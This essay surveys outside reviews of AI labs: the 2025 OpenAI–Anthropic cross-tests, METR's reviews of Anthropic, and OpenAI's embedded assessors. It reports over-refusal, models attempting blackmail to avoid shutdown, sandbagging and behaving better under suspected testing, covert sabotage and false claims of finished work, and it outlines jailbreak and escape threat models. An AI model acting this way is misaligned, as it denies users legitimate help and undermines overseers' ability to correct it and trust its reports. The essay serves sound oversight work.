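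### The design of the OpenAI–Anthropic exchange

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their exchange in June and July 2025 and published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025), and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both Claude models, as well as o3 and o4-mini, can reason in writing before they answer, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly.

Each company mostly used the safety tests it already ran on its own models, with few changes. Each also relaxed some safeguards outside the model, such as filters, that would have interrupted the tests. Access was otherwise limited, and OpenAI tested Claude through the public interface that customers use. All the models had already been released, so the findings could not delay a launch.

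*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, gives the other half of the results.

| | OpenAI's tests of Claude | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming | Help with misuse, sycophancy, whistleblowing, blackmail, sabotage |
| Method | Fixed prompts, and 13 simulated tasks with 100 runs each | Thousands of simulated conversations, hand-built scenarios, and 50 automated investigations per model |
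| Scoring | Largely automatic graders, with manual checks | Largely Claude models |
| A good result for the rival | Claude was best at keeping to the operator's instructions when users contradicted them | o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures |
| A bad result for the rival | Claude refused up to 70% of questions in tests of factual knowledge | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini readily helped with simulated misuse |

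### What OpenAI found

One group of tests measured whether a model follows the operator's instructions over a user's. In the simplest test, the operator's instructions contained a password and the user tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores.

To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, such as with a code, a rare language or distracting rules. The Claude models were most vulnerable when the question was about the past. For example, they would refuse to explain how to promote racism but would describe which methods had worked historically. OpenAI's o3 resisted this trick better but was weaker against encoded requests.

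The tests of factual knowledge showed a difference in how readily the models answered as much as in ability. OpenAI asked about real people and obscure facts without letting the models search the web. The Claude models seldom invented an answer because they often declined to give one. On the questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also made up more answers. On a separate set of short questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. OpenAI said that Claude's refusals limited its usefulness. A company more concerned about false answers might have reported the same figures as a success for Claude.

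The last group of tests looked for scheming, which here means taking a forbidden action or lying about it. OpenAI had designed the 13 tasks with Apollo Research. One gives the model an impossible programming job to see whether it falsely claims to have finished. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least overall. Opus 4 did worse with written reasoning than without it, and o4-mini was similarly weak.

### What Anthropic found

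Anthropic's most serious finding was that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help with simulated requests about drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Claude Opus 4 resisted more, though not always, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

Every model from both companies also showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, and sometimes endorsed a simulated user's delusions. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. Every model attempted blackmail to keep itself running when a scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong motive. The Claude models succeeded more often in tests of covert sabotage, mainly because they were better at long tasks in general. o4-mini was good at sabotage relative to its general ability.

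Anthropic also looked for needless refusals. They were most frequent in o3, at about 4% of extreme edge cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

Both companies warned against reading much into the comparison. OpenAI said its tests were deliberately difficult and did not directly represent real-world misbehaviour. Anthropic called its scenarios artificial. Anthropic was not acutely worried about sabotage or loss of control by any of the models, but it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

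### Why a rival's bias runs the other way

A company has a commercial reason to miss faults in its own model and to find them in a competitor's. A rival's praise is therefore strong evidence, but its criticism needs checking. On this reasoning, the most persuasive result of the exchange is Anthropic's finding that o3 was better aligned than its own Opus 4. The finding about weapons and drugs suited Anthropic, so it deserves more scrutiny. Anthropic made some of that scrutiny possible by releasing evaluation materials.

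OpenAI did not dispute the main criticisms. It said they broadly matched problems it was already working on, and that GPT-5, which it launched in early August, was much better on sycophancy and misuse. Anthropic had not tested GPT-5 in the exchange, so readers had to rely on OpenAI's review of its own model for that claim.

Rivals may also go easy on each other. Each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which gave both a reason to be polite. They also share an interest in persuading governments and customers that advanced AI is reasonably safe. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, warns that two dominant companies could end up certifying each other, which would make it harder for smaller competitors to enter the market and would not make models much safer. The mixed results of 2025 do not look like mutual certification,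 but the exchange was a pilot on models already in use. The companies would be more tempted to trade favours if each one's launches depended on the other's approval.

### Testing an unfamiliar model

A rival company has expert staff, but they usually know less about the model than the people who built it. This can distort a result even if the testers are fair.

Automatic grading caused the clearest error. In the jailbreak test, the Claude models at first scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read a large sample of the apparent failures and concluded that grader errors caused most of the difference. One prompt asked how a landlord could politely turn away families, old people and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused, and the grader marked this as a success. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria that a landlord must apply equally to everyone, and the grader marked this as a failure.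 Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude, perhaps because the grader handled its ways of declining badly. OpenAI deserves credit for checking, since the uncorrected score favoured its own models.

The origin of the prompts probably favored Claude. Human red teamers had found many of the attacks in the conflicting-instructions test by working on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI reused them unchanged on Claude. Attacks that exploit one model's weaknesses may miss another's, so Claude's excellent score could partly reflect the fact that many of the attacks were developed against other models. OpenAI had also developed almost all the scheming tasks against its own smaller reasoning models, yet it found almost no difference between the two companies' models on those tasks.

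OpenAI's models accept a developer message, a layer of instructions between the operator's and the user's. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left this layer out of the main comparison to be fair to Claude. When OpenAI used it in a test where the model acts as a maths tutor and must not give away answers, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose above 0.75. An outsider who did not know about the layer might have reported the lower scores without it as the models' normal behaviour.

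Anthropic had similar trouble testing OpenAI's models. Most of its tests used a text-based set-up that departed from OpenAI's recommended practice and may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests also relied on prefilling, in which the tester writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it, but OpenAI did not offer this to outside users. Claude models did much of the summarising and scoring, and may have favoured answers that resembled their own.

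Engineers from the tested company could correct many such errors if they saw the set-up beforehand, but they could also persuade the tester to drop a valid finding. A sensible compromise would let them comment on the set-up before the tests and on factual mistakes afterwards, while the tester makes the final decision and publishes any disagreement.

### Attempts to repeat the exchange

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a second round of testing. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported this in September 2026, when OpenAI was reconsidering its safety strategy after a series of cybersecurity incidents. According to Ehsan, citing a podcast's summary of the reporting, the companies reached the formal contract stage before abandoning the deal for unknown reasons.

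Ehsan suggests three possible reasons. Privileged access lets a competitor see where a model fails, which is normally a trade secret. The competitor could also use the answers for distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs. A company that launched a model after a documented warning from a rival could face heavy legal liability if something went wrong. Liability seems the most serious objection to a test before launch, though it applies to a warning from any outside evaluator. Distillation is a weaker objection because, unless the new model is still secret, a competitor can already collect answers by paying for ordinary access.

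A reviewer who is also a competitor can easily lose access over a commercial dispute. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that soon after the pilot ended, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access, saying the team had used Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the two matters were unrelated, and Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

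In July 2026 Elon Musk proposed that leading AI companies review one another's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). He also wanted the companies to hold a call about safety and security every few weeks. Review before release could change a launch decision, which the 2025 exchange could not. But it would also expose far more valuable secrets, so companies would probably resist it more.

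Companies can test rivals' public models without a reciprocal deal. In 2026 Anthropic ran simulations on models from six developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Anthropic models. It looked for models that complied with harmful requests or acted on motives of their own against the user's instructions. One-sided tests avoid the bargaining that delayed the second exchange. But the developer being tested has no duty to relax its safeguards or explain how its model works, and it can dismiss an unwelcome result as a competitor's attack.

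## METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR does not sell AI models, so it lacks the commercial motives that make a rival's review hard to interpret. Between October 2025 and November 2026, its work on Anthropic grew from commenting on one document to having a team of six with workspace inside the company.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began inside the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and became a separate organisation around the end of 2023. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) puts its staff at about 35. METR accepts no cash from AI companies, but it acknowledges on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, which in practice means free use of their models.

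METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to assess regularly whether the AI industry poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its most advanced systems. METR wanted to judge each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. This requires evidence about internal monitoring, security and how staff use AI, which reviewers can't get by prompting a public model.

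### The pilot review of October 2025

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a misaligned model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low, though not negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. It considered nine ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as hiding a back door in code, poisoning the training data of its successors, or copying itself out of the company. Anthropic supported its argument with three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it probably had no dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

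In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR checked this argument without running new tests. METR read the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, samples from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not reached a danger threshold for autonomy. It also interviewed key employees.

METR used an assurance checklist to ask Anthropic to confirm facts that the verdict would depend on, and followed up on several points. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, whether training could have made the model's written reasoning less trustworthy, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers, and it had no independent way to verify most of them. A reviewer in this position can find a weak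 inference or an inconsistency, but would probably miss a careful false statement.

The review changed the risk report. METR classed its objections as minor, significant or critical, with critical meaning likely to affect the main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed 3 and 9. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared. METR says the published risk report addresses many of them.

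One remaining disagreement was about sandbagging. Anthropic had argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since a weak model gets less use and so has fewer chances to do damage. METR replied that such a model might want to avoid detection, or mislead researchers about the pace of progress, while it waited for a better opportunity. A more serious disagreement was about whether Opus 4 could carry out complex sabotage without leaving signs in its written reasoning. Anthropic argued that it could not. METR thought the model could have misaligned tendencies, closer to instinct, that it never wrote down. This possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence, but it still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much harm.

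Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts it planned to make to its own report. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found the cuts reasonable, as they were fairly small and mostly technical, but wanted readers to know more about how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between an older model and Opus 4. Anthropic then stated in the public version that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, but did not publish the estimate. Readers could still follow nearly all of Anthropic's argument and knew which missing figures mattered.

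### A survey of 16 people

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised that report between 11 February and 3 March, and METR published a separate review of each version with an appendix on the differences. This is good practice because readers who see only a reviewer's final text cannot tell whether the company fixed a problem or persuaded the reviewer to drop the criticism.

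In May, METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, and this time its criticism was much harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it could not automate research elsewhere either. Anthropic could no longer use tests to show that the model couldn't do that job, because its models now scored near the top of most of them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

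A sample of 16 cannot rule out much. If one in ten Anthropic researchers thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 19% of the time. METR also criticised the survey's wording and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people judge such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, about 6% of the sample, as a "no".

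METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation of research. AI could speed up research substantially long before it replaced researchers, and the speed-up could contribute to the same danger. Six months later, METR reported a large speed-up at Anthropic.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The lack of reports is weaker evidence, since a company might not announce such automation, but many people had been using the model for months by then, and METR's evaluation results seem solid.

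The May review is the best evidence that METR will embarrass Anthropic when it has reason to. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic could have endorsed the conclusion and mentioned the survey only in a footnote. Still, the criticism did Anthropic little harm, because Opus 4.6 was already on sale, METR endorsed the conclusion, and Anthropic was free to revise the text. METR recommended a bigger survey and other evidence that would give earlier warning. By August, Anthropic's private Risk Report did include such leading indicators, though METR's advice may not have been the reason.

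### From documents to desks

According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks in March 2026 red teaming some of Anthropic's internal systems for security and for monitoring AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has since done similar work at OpenAI.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, tried a procedure for covering several companies at once. METR wrote private reports, the companies approved what it could disclose from them, and METR then published a joint account of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Without that statement, readers could not know whether the approval step had removed something important.

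In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. The company also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

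Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) followed on 15 October with the terms for METR.

- **Access.** Six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, as 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports. Anthropic also gives them company computers and a place to work.
- **Publication.** METR publishes its risk assessments, and Anthropic has no veto. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, presents this as a promise that the company cannot silence them.
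- **Redaction.** Anthropic can require cuts only in defined categories of sensitive information.
- **Comment on redactions.** METR may tell readers that Anthropic has made cuts and whether its findings depend on the missing material.

Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. As far as cash is concerned, METR meets the financial condition better than most evaluators. But an evaluator that works on Anthropic's computers, in its offices, and with access it granted probably can't meet the operational condition.

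The categories for redaction are also broader than they may sound. Anthropic says it cannot publish commercially sensitive information, such as details about computing and training, or information that would help malicious actors. An assessment of how fast a company improves its models will consist largely of details about computing and training. A ban on vetoes protects the conclusion of such a report, but the company might still be able to redact the evidence for it.

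Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Since SecureBio helped to write AEF-1, it would need to explain any limit on publication that went beyond confidential material. The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. A large consulting firm like Accenture may well advise clients on AI products or use them itself, so readers would need to know how much of that business involves Anthropic.

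Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It is fair to ask for repeatable tests, because outsiders cannot repeat an assessment based mostly on private data and interviews, however well METR conducts it.

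### The assessment of November 2026

The first big publication after the October announcement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November. METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. The full report ran to about 100 pages.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

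*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. It therefore still relied on Anthropic's measurements, as it had in 2025, but it could now ask the researchers what the numbers meant.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave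 figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One possible explanation for Anthropic's higher figure is that its earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Staff who answered informal polls on the company's Slack estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which is consistent with its criticism of the survey in May.

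Anthropic cut a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. That may be the most alarming finding in the report, and readers can't check it without the bottleneck details, so those cuts matter a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats the finding as a central conclusion and regrets the redactions.

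Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because if METR is right that AI research is speeding up dangerously, publishing ways to speed it up further would make the problem worse. But the same reason could justify hiding almost any finding about fast progress. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is now its responsible scaling officer, conceded that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

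These heavy redactions were probably made under older terms than those Anthropic had promised three weeks earlier, so they may not conflict with that promise. METR's access began on 12 August, two months before the announcement, and METR says Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than a right to make cuts in defined categories. The October terms might not have protected much of the evidence from redaction either, because estimates of algorithmic progress seem very similar to the training information that Anthropic calls commercially sensitive.

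Anthropic also influenced what METR studied. The plan had included a check of how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Unlike a redaction, which leaves a visible gap next to a finding, a cancelled check produces no finding. Bot Mutiny reports the cancellation from METR's own account, so the public knows about it only because METR chose to disclose it.

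METR also disclosed a personal conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Bak-Coleman is presumably referring to this case when he criticises AEF-1's checklist. METR's precaution was sensible, though a stricter evaluator would have taken the person off the project when the job talks began.

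### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access to private documents revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public about its research speed and what it told METR.

| Statement | Estimate of the speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public Risk Report, August 2026 | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private version of the same report | Just below 2 as a central estimate, more likely too high than too low, but plausibly above 2 overall |
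| METR's calculation from figures in the private report | 1.97 on one leading indicator |
| METR's assessment, November 2026 | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |

Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since its estimate of 1.97 was below 2 and the company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low. But the statement was also misleading, because someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine 1.3 or 1.5 and would not guess that Anthropic thought it might have passed 2. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

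The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic set a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress counts as dramatically accelerated under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy when two conditions hold. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Early in November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

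Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

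Anthropic has some grounds to disagree. If its rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the rate by about 1.8. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, and METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, may have been a slow period for Anthropic. Both points favour "not yet", but they don't justify a public risk report leaving out the fact that the company considered a factor above 2 plausible.

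Without METR, the public would probably not have learned about the private wording. Anthropic also deserves some credit because, according to METR, it could have redacted the comparison but did not.

### METR's ties to Anthropic

Gyges published the sharpest criticism of METR's independence on 16 September 2026, before the October terms and the November assessment. The essay's title is a question, which its subtitle answers with "No."

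METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest, and that a similar history between the accountant's managers and the client's managers would also matter. Gyges believes METR as an organisation would probably have to step aside under this standard, and challenges it to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. Such a review would show whether Gyges is right, which METR's general disclosure cannot, and would probably cost METR little compared with the credibility it might gain.

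Part of the argument about money is that METR refuses cash but accepts tokens, which are the main thing AI companies sell. Gyges values them in the millions of dollars but concedes that METR would never resell them. METR cannot pay salaries with tokens, so they are worth less to it than the same sum in cash, but it would otherwise need grants to buy them. Several companies supply METR with tokens, so it does not depend on Anthropic alone.

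The second part is a chain of donors. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, once gave money to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR seems to have mostly ended its direct link with Coefficient Giving. But METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Coefficient Giving funded that programme. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

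Even if the suspicion is correct, the funding chain shows only that people with a stake in Anthropic indirectly support METR, not that they want gentle reviews. A donor who owns part of Anthropic and worries about AI risk may want a harsh reviewer or a lenient one. The chain is therefore a weaker objection than the social ties, but $10 million is a lot of money for an organisation of 35 people, and METR should disclose the connection in its reports on Anthropic.

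Staffing is a simpler problem. Anthropic employs thousands of people, while METR's work for the November assessment took about 28 person-weeks. Even the new team of six can look at only a small part of what the company does, so they will have to choose what to examine, and Anthropic staff will inevitably know better where the problems are.

Finally, Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Tern Labs, the invented evaluator, faced the same pressure over its contracts, though METR stands to lose information rather than fees.

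METR's defence is partly that it never claimed to be an auditor or overseer. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement, denies that METR intended to claim "to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight. METR gave a similar warning about the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in June 2026. The denial answers a charge of false advertising, and Gyges is unfair to call METR complicit in a lie when it had publicly disowned the role. But METR titled its November report an "Independent Assessment". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) accordingly attributed the finding to "an independent monitoring group", and most people who read that will never see the older statement.

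METR's record does not settle the dispute. It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about catastrophic risk in October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026. A captured reviewer would have done that, and so would an honest one if the risk really was low. The headline of the November assessment doesn't help much either, because it is unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. "Twice as fast" supports the slowdown Amodei was calling for, but it may also appeal to people thinking of buying shares. The better evidence is in the details Anthropic had no reason to welcome, such as the miscounted survey answer, the dropped check and the private estimate. They suggest that METR reaches its own conclusions and is willing to publish awkward ones. It is unknown how METR would behave if it thought a model too dangerous to release, which is when the personal ties would matter most.

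### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei defended embedded evaluators by comparing them to government bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside bank employees. Anthropic repeated the comparison when it announced the METR team. In the United States, for example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has long kept resident examiners at the largest national banks.

| | Resident bank examiner | METR's team at Anthropic |
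|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | A government agency | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The agency, largely from compulsory fees on banks | METR, from grants and donations, with free tokens from Anthropic |
| Basis for access | Law | Anthropic's consent |
| Power over the company | The agency can order changes, impose fines and remove managers | None, apart from publication |
| Publication | Examination reports stay confidential | METR publishes, after any redactions |
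| Who can end the arrangement | The agency or lawmakers | Anthropic |

METR's reviewers and bank examiners work in similar ways day to day. Both sit in the building of the organisation they review, read internal records, and can ask nearby staff what a number means. Both also risk becoming too friendly with the staff. Bank supervisors rotate their examiners for this reason, but rotation is harder for an organisation of METR's size.

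The comparison with bank examiners fails because METR lacks their authority, as Gyges argues. A bank cannot opt out of supervision if it dislikes the examiner's findings. Gyges overstates the point by saying that bank regulators send people to prison, since they refer suspected crimes to prosecutors and courts decide. But regulators can fine a bank or remove its managers, so they do not depend on its goodwill the way METR depends on Anthropic's.

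METR's one advantage over a bank examiner is that it can tell the public what it found. This is also its only real power, so redactions hurt METR much more than secrecy hurts an examiner, whose secret findings can still lead to orders that the bank must obey. When Anthropic redacts a METR finding, no outsider with the power to act on it can see it unless Anthropic agrees.

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that withholding this information makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off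 that Anthropic continues to assess. The refusal is understandable, because a parliamentary committee is not an ideal place for trade secrets. Refusing a government body that already handles secret information about AI models, such as AISI, would be harder to justify. Anthropic could offer METR's full report to such a body without any change in the law.

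## OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme for outside reviewers on 16 November 2026, a month after Anthropic set out METR's terms. Anthropic had given one organisation broad access, whereas OpenAI signed agreements with four (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) and gave each a narrower task. OpenAI hoped to improve on the usual arrangement, in which outsiders test a model shortly before launch.

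### Short tests before launch

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI listed METR, Apollo, the security firm Pattern Labs, and the British and American government institutes among its testers. It gave assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model, which are versions saved before training was complete, and the launch candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged for outside teams to use their own methods to test the model on long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and computer attacks.

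Reviewers had freedom in these tests but little time. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. It found low rates of misbehaviour and said these results were not substantial evidence either way.

If a tester runs 300 tasks and sees no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a company whose AI agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day would have 1,000 acts of sabotage daily. With more time, the tester could run more tasks and lower this upper limit. But more tasks of the same kind would not help if the model behaves better whenever it suspects a test. Apollo had found signs of such suspicion in about half of its samples from GPT-5.5.

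Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds two objections to testing only the final version. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on company procedures that a tester with access only to the model can't check, such as whether monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm.

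Apollo cites an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. It argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it wants to do embedded work. The argument still seems right, because a test just before launch cannot prevent harm that occurred during development.

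### Who the four are and what they assess

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. In 2024 it tested six leading models and found that several could scheme when strongly nudged towards a goal. It has tested OpenAI's models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Goodfire is a company specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum and makes Docent, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave.

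Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces much of OpenAI's announcement, and the assessors have published some of their own terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Time and access | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly resist control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training records and monitoring data | Needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish what employees say, unless it can establish the facts itself |
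| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Goodfire's own platform for analysing model internals | Works primarily for OpenAI's internal researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing checks missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Covers only one run in the first phase |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks on site; a handful of models and selected internal tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |

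Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run, so it may look for problems that OpenAI did not think to ask about. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor models for misbehaviour.

The AI Evaluator Forum asked companies in its September letter to embed several evaluators with different expertise and to let them explain where their conclusions differ. Of the four organisations OpenAI chose, Apollo and METR will both look for misbehaviour during training, so one may catch something the other missed. The four tasks otherwise overlap less, so readers will often have to rely on a single assessor for a finding.

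The two nonprofits have the simplest pay arrangements. Transluce takes no fee for the pilot, and METR accepts no cash from AI companies. Apollo and Goodfire need closer attention because each has a product to sell. Goodfire's platform is part of its assessment, and Apollo's website promotes a product called Watcher. If OpenAI became a large customer for either product, the assessor selling it would have trouble meeting the Forum's condition on other commercial business, even if it charged nothing for the assessment.

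### Transluce's terms in practice

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which Transluce published three days before OpenAI's announcement, gives the terms in the most detail. The pilot starts in early December 2026. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and read transcripts from earlier training and test runs, as well as the model's raw written reasoning. They can also run some of their own tests.

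OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check outsiders who will read its unreleased work, and banks and defence contractors run similar checks. But OpenAI could also use the check to keep out a known critic. Transluce could reduce this risk by publishing how many people it proposed and how many OpenAI rejected.

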